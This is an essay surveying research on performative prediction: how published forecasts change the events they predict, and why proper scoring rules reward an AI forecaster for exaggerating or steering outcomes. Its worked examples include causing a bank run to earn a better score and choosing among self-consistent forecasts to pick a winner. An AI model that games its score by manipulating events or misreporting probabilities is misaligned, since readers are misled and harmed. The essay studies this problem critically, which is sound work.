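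How often this happens is less clear. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the physicist John Barrow objected that Simon's argument was invalid because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. This seems overstated for forecasts of vote shares. If each of a million voters has their own threshold for switching sides, the share moves one vote at a time, and some forecast will be right to within about one part in a million. The objection is much more convincing when one official decides for everyone, as in the pandemic example.

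Even then, uncertainty can smooth out the jump. *Fixed points and free will* makes this point about an agent who reads a prediction of its own action. An agent that acts deterministically can make every prediction wrong, but if its action probabilities vary continuously with the prediction, some prediction is correct. The forecaster's ignorance has a similar effect, because Oesterheld and colleagues define f by averaging over anything the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the policy makers' threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.55, with every value equally likely. The probability of many cases then falls linearly from 1 at a forecast of 0.45 to 0 at a forecast of 0.55, so a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent.

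I would not want to lean on that 0.5, though.

A forecast of 0.51 would lower the probability to 0.4, and an official who knows that the threshold is really 0.48 can already tell that the cases won't come.

Correct forecasts can also fail to exist in economic models without such an obvious jump. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of exchange under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

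Perdomo's own answer to Morgenstern is to let the forecaster randomise. The forecaster runs a learning algorithm that adjusts its forecasting rule after each outcome, then picks one of the rules it has used at random. Its forecasts pass a chosen set of calibration checks with an error roughly proportional to 1/√n after n rounds, however much f jumps. In the pandemic example, a forecaster could switch at random between forecasts just below and just above one half. The average forecast would be about 0.5, and many cases would follow about half the time. But many cases would follow every forecast just below one half and none of those just above it, so each individual forecast would still be wrong by about 0.5. The forecasts would be accurate only on average, which is a weaker standard than Boeken and colleagues' definition of a correct forecast.

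### One correct forecast or several

If the strength of influence L is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. The curve is continuous, so there is at least one. If there were two, f(p) would change by as much as p between them, but it can change by at most L times as much. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.4. Buck's method works here, since a forecaster who starts at 0.8 and keeps adjusting will go to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on towards 0.4.

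An L of 1 or more allows several self-consistent forecasts but does not guarantee them. A continuous curve that only falls crosses the diagonal once, however steep it is. The curve can cross more than once only if the probability of the event rises at least as fast as the forecast over some range. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic on a road tends to clear it.

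The bank's curve crosses the diagonal at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The crossing at 0.6 differs from the other two because the curve is steeper than the diagonal there, with a slope of 1.225, so small mistakes near 0.6 grow. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps adjusting will go to 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and eventually down to 0.1, while one who starts at 0.7 will go to 0.718, 0.738 and eventually up to 0.9. Only a forecaster who solves for the crossing directly or happens to start at exactly 0.6 will announce 0.6.

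Palacio-Vera's main criticism of Grunberg and Modigliani is that solving the equation requires the forecaster to know how people will react, including how far they believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast changes whenever their trust does. Suppose the newspaper loses credibility, so that readers react as before half the time and ignore the forecast the other half, when the chance of a run is 30%. The response function is now 0.5f(p) + 0.15. Its steepest slope is about 0.62, which is below 1, so the three earlier self-consistent forecasts are replaced by a single one at about 0.25.

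### Honesty does not settle what to print

With the original readers, the AI can print 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 and be honest by the standard of self-consistency. The bank will probably survive if the AI prints 0.1 and probably have a run if it prints 0.9. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer one forecast over the other. In the extreme case where f(p) = p, readers bring about whatever probability the AI announces, so every number from 0 to 1 is honest by this standard.

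Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the main problem with asking for self-consistent answers is that there can be more than one. He imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes the probability of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable. Her question doesn't determine which of these the AI should report, so the AI makes a decision about her company by choosing one. A capable system could learn to use that freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers.

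Oesterheld and colleagues suggest asking the AI to choose the self-consistent forecast with the best consequences. This is fairly easy for the bank, because hardly anyone wants a run. It is much harder for an election in which one self-consistent forecast favours each candidate, because the AI would be choosing the winner. They also suggest using such an AI only when there is exactly one self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. But in their setting the people asking don't know f, so they may not be able to tell whether these conditions hold.

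A fixed rule would take the choice away from the AI. For example, the AI could start from the probability of a run if the paper prints nothing, then keep adjusting until the forecast settles. But the forecast would still influence whether a run happens. If two banks had identical readers but initial probabilities of 0.59 and 0.61, their forecasts would be 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Heitzig instead proposes having the AI report a set of probabilities rather than pick one.

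### Forecasts that cause their own truth

Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" as another name for self-consistent, but the term originally meant something narrower. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton used it for a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He told the story of the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors believed the rumour and withdrew their savings, and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. A correct prediction about the comet is self-consistent, but it isn't self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

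King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four parts. Applied to a bank run, they are:

- **Credentials:** something leads depositors to treat the forecast as credible. It need not be good evidence, and the newspaper's reputation may be enough.
- **Employment:** depositors act on the forecast by withdrawing their money.
- **Employment-sensitivity:** the withdrawals affect the bank, as they might not if a central bank stood ready to replace the cash.
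- **Realization:** the run happens, and it happens because of how depositors used the forecast.

King and Mertens note that bank runs need a fuller account, because they depend on many people making and using predictions at once. They also drop Merton's requirement that the prediction start out false. They call a forecast *transformative* if the run would not have happened without it, and *operative* if it caused the run but something else would have caused one anyway. In the same way, a bonfire can cause a forest fire that lightning would soon have started. A forecast that would have guaranteed the outcome but played no part in producing it is *self-securing*, and they do not count it as self-fulfilling.

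A forecaster's track record does not separate these cases. Suppose each of a hundred banks has a 20% chance of a run if the paper prints nothing. If the AI prints 0.9 for all of them, about 90 will have runs instead of about 20. The forecasts will have caused at least 70 runs, yet the record will look perfect. If the AI prints 0.1 instead, about 10 banks will have runs, and the record will look just as good because the forecast made itself true by preventing about ten runs. Measuring the effect of either forecast requires knowing the 20%, which nobody can observe once the paper has printed something.

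Sometimes a forecast changes only the measurement. King and Mertens give the example of software that predicts where crime will be high. The police send more patrols there and record more crime, even if people in the area behave as before. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the same essay more generously. In such cases, even a forecast that matches the recorded outcomes may give listeners a less accurate picture of what is happening.

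Merton warned that self-fulfilling prophecies perpetuate "a reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right all along. King and Mertens describe a 1960s experiment in which researchers told teachers that certain children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more in IQ than their classmates, although a later review cautioned against overstating effects of this kind. The researchers had chosen the children at random, so the forecasts came true even though they weren't based on any information about the children.

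## Why accuracy scores reward influence

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, a speaker who wants a good score may do better with a different one. When the public reacts to the forecast, p affects both the error and the unpredictability, which add up to an expected Brier loss of

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

A speaker can therefore accept some error in return for an event that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe this as manipulating towards easier problems.

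### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts whether a theatre's appeal for money will reach its target. Readers give more when they expect the appeal to succeed, so if the AI publishes a probability p, the actual probability of success becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, because f(0.6) = 0.6.

| Forecast | Chance of success | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
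|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If the AI announces that the appeal is certain to succeed, it will be wrong one time in five, and it knows this. It still gets a better score than it would by printing 0.6, because the extra donations remove 0.08 of unpredictability and the exaggeration adds only 0.04 of error. For this response function the loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so it keeps falling all the way up to a forecast of 1. That makes 1 the *score-maximising forecast*, the one with the best expected score once its own effect counts. (The literature calls such a forecast performatively optimal.)

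The predictive definition of honesty has the same problem. A reader who would otherwise have given the appeal a 50% chance has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the true probability is, so it doesn't matter whether we calculate that loss with or without the extra donations. Printing 0.6 reduces the reader's expected loss to 0.24, an improvement of 0.01, while printing 1 reduces it to 0.20, an improvement of 0.05. Under the simple version of the definition, the exaggerated forecast of 1 is therefore five times as honest as the accurate forecast of 0.6.

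Telling readers that the appeal is certain to succeed leaves them unaware of the risk, even if they end up with better forecasts and the theatre gets its money. A builder who starts work because of that forecast has a 20% chance of not being paid and has had no warning. A reader who saw 0.6 knew how much risk there was.

### Weaker influence

The theatre's readers are unusually easy to sway. Suppose instead that f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, so that each extra ten points in the forecast adds only two points to the chance of success. The self-consistent forecast is still 0.6, with a loss of 0.24. The loss is now lowest at a forecast of about 0.633, where the true probability is about 0.607 and the loss is 0.2393. The AI therefore still scores better by overstating the chance than by forecasting honestly, though the overstatement is less than three points and the gain is tiny.

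A small exaggeration improves the score because the score squares the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so a small gap adds very little error. The outcome's unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.61 creates a gap of 0.008, which adds 0.000064 to the expected error. The same move lowers the unpredictability by about 0.0004, roughly six times as much.

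*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper, explains why accuracy scores reward influence by comparing a forecaster to a trader. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading in a certain kind of betting market, where contracts pay $1 if the event happens. Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts on an event with a 60% chance, and buying one more for 62 cents would generate enough excitement to raise the chance to 61%. The trader expects to lose a cent on the new contract but gain a cent on each of the other hundred. In the same way, an honest forecaster who has raised their forecast to the right probability has a stake in the event, and so a reason to raise the forecast further.

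For the Brier loss we can work out exactly how far to go. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. This holds whenever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the weaker example, the slope is 0.2 and the report is 0.133 above one half, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.133, or about 0.027.

The equation also shows that if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the best report is more extreme than the truth, so forecasts above one half are too high and those below it are too low. A commenter on the post suggested that this might explain why people are systematically overconfident. If confidence helps people succeed, they gain the most by being more confident than is accurate.

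If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the report that scores best is closer to one half than the true probability is. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an election in which a very confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so the race gets closer as the forecast moves away from one half. Suppose the favourite would have an 80% chance of winning without any influence from the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is then about 0.73, but the forecaster scores best by reporting 0.68, which leaves the favourite with a 76% chance. The forecaster gains by understating the favourite's chance because a less confident forecast keeps the result more predictable.

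Chan also gives a formula for the best report when the response function is a straight line. The table applies this formula to events whose self-consistent forecast is always 0.6, so an honest speaker's loss is 0.24 in every row.

| Strength of influence, L | Best report | Resulting probability | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.2399 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.2393 |
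| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.053 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.2000 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.1200 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.0400 |

The exaggeration is modest until L reaches about 0.3 and then grows quickly. When L is 0.5 or more, the best report is always certainty unless the self-consistent forecast is exactly one half, so even an event with a self-consistent forecast of 0.51 would be reported as certain. As L rises above 0.5, the gap between the report and the event's actual probability shrinks again, but only because the public's response moves that probability closer to the false forecast. Of the bottom four rows, the last has the most accurate report and is also the one where the AI has changed the probability the most.

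Chan's experts also face an audit, which is more likely to catch them the further their report is from the truth. With an expected fine of (p − 0.6)², the best report falls from 0.633 to about 0.613 when L is 0.2, and from 1 to 0.65 when L is 0.5. It never reaches 0.6. The expected fine is another square, so like the error it is close to zero for a small lie. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that such an audit assumes somebody already knows the true probability.

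### Causing a bank run for a better score

The exaggeration in the theatre example at least helped the theatre, but the bank example is worse. The self-consistent forecast of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, a run happens 94.6% of the time (f(1) = 0.946), and the expected loss is 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

Among low forecasts, the AI's best choice is about 0.03. The bank then has an 8.2% chance of a run, and the AI's loss is 0.078. This is lower than the loss from the self-consistent forecast but higher than the loss from announcing that a run is certain.

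Measuring forecast improvement gives the same ranking. A reader who would correctly put the risk at 20% without the forecast has an expected loss of 0.16. Printing 0.1 reduces that loss by 0.07, and printing 1 reduces it by 0.106.

Forecasting a run scores better because, once readers have responded, a forecast of 1 has a 5.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 8.1% for a forecast of 0. If these figures were reversed, the AI would maximise its score by forecasting that the bank is perfectly safe, which would prevent nearly all runs. So whether the AI saves or destroys the bank depends on a difference of less than three percentage points in how readers respond to extreme forecasts. The AI doesn't need to have anything against the bank, and what happens to people's savings doesn't affect which forecast it chooses.

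Requiring the AI to print a self-consistent forecast would stop it from lying, but it could still influence the outcome by choosing among such forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule always favours an extreme self-consistent forecast over one that lies between two others. For the bank, a forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have a loss of 0.09. If readers make the event exactly as likely as the AI announces, so that f(p) = p, the loss is p(1 − p) and the AI does best by making the event either certain or impossible.

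*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* extends this reasoning to warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or controlled by a misaligned AI. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because it covers only one yes-or-no forecast at a time. An AI that can only change the probability of a bank run can't make anything else more predictable. The post suggests that influence may compound across many forecasts, which seems plausible, but its model doesn't include this.

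### Every proper scoring rule has this problem

The same problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for any such rule and any forecast p* other than 0 or 1, there is a response function with L below 1 for which p* is the only self-consistent forecast but some other report has a better expected score.

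The proof starts with the case where the public's response makes every forecast come true. The expected reward for announcing p is then G(p), the height at p of the strictly convex curve that defines the scoring rule. Such a curve has no maximum between its endpoints, so some other forecast p′ earns more than p*. If the public responds very slightly less strongly, so that every forecast other than p* misses by a little, the reward for p′ falls only slightly and still exceeds the reward for p*.

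For example, let f(p) = 0.025 + 0.95p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Announcing 1 makes the event 97.5% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.025.

A scoring rule alone therefore can't guarantee complete honesty. If the public ignores forecasts, only a strictly proper rule makes the truth the uniquely best report. But every such rule rewards a false report if the public responds to forecasts in certain ways. Boeken and colleagues later proved a related impossibility result for forecasters who give a separate forecast for each action the listener might take.

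Proposition 1 requires only one counterexample for each scoring rule, and its proof constructs one by making the forecast's influence on the public very strong. Such cases might be rare. Theorem 2 of the same paper addresses this possibility by drawing the public's response function at random from a broad family of smooth curves. With probability one, no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

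For a yes-or-no event, the error is zero at a self-consistent forecast p*, and a tiny change in p has almost no effect on it. The change does affect how predictable the event is, which changes the expected score at a rate of f′(p*)G′(p*). For p* to be the best report, this product must be zero, so either the response function f or G must be flat there. For the Brier loss, G is flat only at one half. A randomly drawn response curve could satisfy one of these conditions at its self-consistent forecast, but the probability is zero.

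This result is less serious than it sounds. The theorem excludes families in which influence has a real chance of being exactly zero, so it doesn't apply to forecasts of rain. It also doesn't establish how far the best report is from the truth. If L is 0.01 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, the best report is 0.601, which is dishonest by the theorem's definition but too small a difference to matter to readers. Chan had already shown, for a simpler class of responses, that some reports close to the truth score better than the truth itself, except when the truth is one half. The same caveat about size applies to that result.

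### How large the lie can be

What a reader wants is a limit on the gap. Oesterheld and colleagues provide one in their Theorem 3, which for a yes-or-no event becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The slope f′(p) measures how much influence the speaker has near the report. G′(p) measures how much the rule rewards making the event more or less likely, and the curvature G″(p) measures how heavily it penalizes inaccuracy. A large lie can score well only if the speaker has a lot of influence and the reward for changing the event's probability is large compared with the penalty for inaccuracy.

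For the Brier loss, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the gap is at most L × |p − ½|, which never exceeds L/2 (about 0.71L on the √2 scale that Oesterheld and colleagues use). The gap sometimes reaches L/2. For example, if L is 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.875, the best report is 1 and the true probability is 0.9, so the gap is 0.1.

A reader who sees a forecast of 0.7 and is confident that L is at most 0.1 can conclude from this limit that the true probability is within two percentage points of 0.7. The reader only needs to know how steep the response function can be. They also have to trust that the speaker understands the public and is maximising its expected Brier score, since the limit doesn't cover ordinary mistakes.

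The log score has a tighter limit of about 0.22L. In the theatre example, it strongly discourages announcing certain success, because the penalty is infinite if the appeal fails. The report with the best expected score is about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71, so the report still exaggerates by eleven percentage points. Since the limit depends on the scoring rule, one could try to design a rule that minimizes it.

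A second limit covers the distance between the best report p and the self-consistent forecast p*, provided that L is below 1. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* equals f(p*), this last distance is at most L|p − p*|. Rearranging gives

|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L),

which for the Brier loss is at most L/(2 − 2L). This is Theorem 4. At L = 0.2 it allows a distance of 0.125, and the example with 0.875 and 1 reaches it.

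As L approaches 1, this second limit becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better one exists. For example, an event might have a 2.4% chance of happening after a forecast of 0%. Its probability rises by 0.97 percentage points for each point in the forecast until both reach 80%, and stays at 80% for any higher forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. Announcing 0% has an expected loss of only 0.024. The speaker therefore announces 0%, and the event has a 2.4% chance of happening instead of the 80% chance it would have had after an honest forecast.

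This is the case I find most troubling for a predictive definition.

The forecast is off by only 2.4 points, which few readers would notice, so readers who check its accuracy will learn almost nothing about how much the speaker has influenced events.

### Simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues ran two sets of simulations to measure how big these lies typically are. The first used yes-or-no events with straight-line responses, like the ones in the table above, and covered slopes from 0 to 1 and every position of the self-consistent forecast. For both the Brier loss and the log score, the worst gap matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5 and fell after that. For the Brier loss, the gap therefore peaks at about 25 percentage points, when the slope is 0.5 and the self-consistent forecast is close to one half.

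The second set used events with five possible outcomes. The response was again linear, but this time they generated it randomly. For each outcome, they drew a set of five probabilities that would apply if the speaker announced that outcome as certain. A less certain forecast produced the corresponding mixture of these sets. They generated 1,000 of these response functions and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes, leaving 948. They then found the report with the best quadratic score for each remaining function.

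| Straight-line distance | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From best report to resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From best report to self-consistent forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces a distance of about 0.10, which is roughly the size of the average lie. A quarter of the lies are at least 40% larger than that.

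The theoretical limit was much too high here, exceeding the actual gap by 0.404 on average. A version that accounts for how far the report is from giving all five outcomes equal probability came within 0.064 on average. The size of the gap correlated slightly more with the self-consistent forecast's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of influence, L (0.31). This fits the yes-or-no case, where a speaker gains little from a small push if the honest forecast is close to one half.

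I would not read the 0.100 as an estimate for any real forecaster. Nobody fitted these response functions to data, and drawing them at random produces a very impressionable public. The average limit is about 0.504, which corresponds to an average L of about 0.56, so a typical simulated public moved more than halfway towards whatever the speaker announced. If actual publics are closer to 0.05, typical lies will be far smaller. The simulations do show that when influence is strong, large errors don't require a specially constructed response function.

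### The speaker has to count its own effect

All of these results assume that the speaker accounts for p's effect on f(p) when choosing p. A speaker can know exactly how the public reacts to its forecasts and still choose them without considering that reaction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate two ways of getting a low loss. Learning means predicting well under current conditions, and steering means changing the conditions to ones where prediction is easier. In the theatre example, suppose the current conditions are those that follow a forecast of 0.6. If they stayed fixed, announcing 1 would have an expected loss of 0.40, much worse than the 0.24 for honestly announcing 0.6. But announcing 1 also changes the conditions, which lowers its expected loss by 0.20, to 0.20. Since this is below 0.24, a speaker that steers as well as learns would announce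 1, while one that only learns would announce 0.6.

The steering speaker doesn't have to be sure of its influence. Suppose it thinks readers are equally likely to respond as before or to ignore the forecast. If they ignore it, the appeal has a 60% chance of success. On average, the speaker's response function now has a slope of 0.25, and its best report is 0.65. Doubt reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Because the speaker acts on what it believes about its influence, it may exaggerate even if it has none. If everyone ignores the 0.65, the appeal still has a 60% chance of success, and the forecast is five percentage points too high.

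Developers already use the Brier loss to train forecasting agents. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains them on questions whose answers are already known, with the negative of the Brier loss as the main reward. These agents can't influence the outcomes because the events are already over. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same score on live questions and waits for the real-world outcomes. It trained an agent for eight consecutive days and saved a copy after each day. When all the copies were later tested on the same 500 questions, the forecasts generally improved with each day of training.

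When forecasts are scored against a later outcome, the agent can in principle steer that outcome, but only if somebody acts on the forecasts before the outcome is known. If nobody reads them, L is zero and the ordinary guarantee for proper scoring rules applies. If somebody does act on them, whether the agent learns to account for its own effect depends on how training passes the reward back to it.

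## How much forecasts move people, and whether forecasters exploit it

How much the reward for exaggeration matters in practice depends on how steep f is and on whether forecasters paid for accuracy use their influence.

To measure L directly, someone would have to announce different probabilities of the same event to similar populations and count how often the event happened. This is rarely possible, so researchers usually measure one step in the process instead: how far a forecast moves beliefs, how far beliefs move actions, or how far those actions move the outcome. The slope of f is roughly the product of these three effects, so it can be close to zero even when one of them is large.

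On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the US House because of an error in how it handled partial counts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and that US government bond yields jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast moved traders within minutes, but it could hardly affect the election, since people had already cast most of the votes.

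### Facing a prediction of your own choice

A forecast about one person's choice can affect the outcome more directly, because the person who hears it also decides the outcome. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that you would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The prediction is fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

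Many people still chose not to take the dollar. The table shows the share who took only Box B or made the equivalent choice in a written scenario. In one scenario, a job applicant could turn down an interview because another company's AI had already predicted whether they would look elsewhere.

| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
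| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2, no contact with the AI | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| 2, after a chat with the AI | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3, written scenarios (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 4.70. No AI actually made predictions, and the program in the first study always gave Box B alone as its prediction. It made no difference whether people chatted with a model instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. In the scenarios, human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI.

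Naito and Shirado's explanation is that people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, but this can't fully account for the results. Someone who reasons that way and thinks the AI is right with probability p expects 3p from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) from both, so giving up the dollar makes sense only if p is above two-thirds. In the second study, people estimated the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, with no significant difference between those who took one box and those who took both. A few participants seem to have been confused. One expected the AI to predict they would be cautious and took only Box B to defy it, although on that assumption Box B would be empty.

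These three studies vary whether people believe that a prediction exists, not its content, so they do not trace out f. The fourth study comes closer. It had 201 people make the same choice five times and told them the prediction after each round. The AI always predicted Box B alone for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Overall, the share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, though the AI never changed its predictions.

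The rise came from the group for which the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. By the last round, about 69% of that group took both, compared with about 51% of the other group. If we treat the two policies as forecasting probabilities of 1 and 0 that a person will take both boxes, the slope is about 0.18.

That figure is a poor estimate of L because the prediction also set the payoffs. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing, whereas a newspaper's forecast does not by itself empty anyone's account. People could learn from those payoffs to take both boxes without considering the AI. The study had no group that played five rounds against a random device, so we can't separate learning about the payoffs from deference to a predictor. Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% still took only Box B in the last round,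 twice the share in the second study's random groups, but the random groups played only once.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Chan modelled an election on the assumption that a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Westwood and colleagues tested a similar assumption in two experiments.

In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about a hypothetical Senate race. Some saw the projected vote share of a candidate who shared their views, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. Given the assumed polling error, a 55% vote share corresponds to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide.

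The second experiment was a game with 1,171 people and 5,845 rounds. Each player belonged to a team and could pay $1 to vote for it, then gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both assigned at random. A probability of winning 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

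The forecaster Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, said that the evidence contradicted the paper's thesis because people were underconfident when they saw probabilities. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman collects the dispute and finds no support for Silver's claim. But the paper's first experiment does provide some support. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chance at 69.9% on average. The same group expected a landslide, so they were underconfident about who would win and overconfident about the margin. Turnout may depend more on beliefs about the margin than on beliefs about who will win.

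Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, raised a better objection. He pointed out that probabilities distort people's sense of the margin most when the race is lopsided, which is when turnout matters least. He and Shen also found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote, in four studies with 854 people in total. Westwood and colleagues' first experiment is little help on this question, since about 93% of its participants said they would vote whatever they saw.

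Even a large fall in turnout need not change who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing one. If the same proportion of each side's supporters stays home, the favourite's chance of winning doesn't change and f is flat. Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts could have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the sites and channels that carried them had mostly left-leaning audiences.

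A rough calculation shows how large a slope this could produce. Suppose polls put a favourite at 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, which Gelman's post converts to an 84% chance of winning. Suppose also that 7% of the people who see a forecast of 90% stay home but would have voted had it been 50%, and that half of the favourite's supporters see the forecast but only a quarter of the rival's. (The exposure figures are invented.) The favourite's expected share then falls to about 51.6%, and the chance of winning to about 78%. Raising the forecast by 40 points has lowered the chance of winning by six points, a slope of about −0.15. A forecaster minimising its Brier loss would then report about 76% when the true chance was 80%.

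Field experiments suggest that the true effect is smaller. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (*One in a Million*, 2017) ran one with over 16,000 voters in 13 states during the 2010 elections for US governors. They showed some voters the closest recent poll of their race and others the least close, then checked official records to see who had voted. Before seeing a poll, the median voter put the chance of a margin under 100 votes at 10%, which was far too high. The close poll raised voters' estimates by 2.5 percentage points but had no effect on turnout. In 2014 the researchers mailed postcards with such polls to about 125,000 people and could rule out a turnout gain of more than 0.8 percentage points from the close poll.

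These results don't contradict the game, because Gerber and colleagues gave people polls, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. Nobody can check whether people read a postcard, either. Westwood and colleagues also cite a natural experiment in which turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they voted after the release of exit polls. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about who won, and Gerber and colleagues warn that in comparisons like this one, politicians may also be responding to the polls.

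### House prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes a market value estimate, the Zestimate, for each of about 104 million homes. Sellers look at the estimate when they set a price, and Zillow uses listing and sale prices to update its estimates. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured this feedback loop in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh.

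Fu and colleagues measured how Zillow's estimates of home values affect prices. A simple correlation would not show influence, because a nice kitchen could raise both the estimate and the price. They therefore used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and estimates jumped although the houses had not changed. A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.081% for a given asking price.

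The first of these slopes is steep, but both are below 1, so errors shrink with each round of feedback. If each round passed on 73.3% of an error, an estimate that started 10% too high would still be about 2% too high after five rounds. Zillow also averages over comparable homes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. To check this, Fu and colleagues looked at the shocks that hit local markets when the pandemic began in March 2020, and found that the gaps between neighbourhoods faded within a few months.

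Even when a forecast strongly affects the outcome, exaggerating it doesn't necessarily improve the forecaster's score. Suppose Zillow scored its estimates by their squared difference from the sale price. The expected loss would be the squared difference between the estimate and the average price it leads to, plus the variance of the price. If inflating the estimate raised the price without making it less variable, the best-scoring estimate would still be the self-consistent one, which equals the average price it leads to. A yes-or-no event is different because changing its probability also changes its variance.

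Some of Zillow's measured accuracy may still come from its influence on prices. In March 2022 the company reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Most of that difference presumably comes from knowing the asking price, which partly follows Zillow's earlier estimate.

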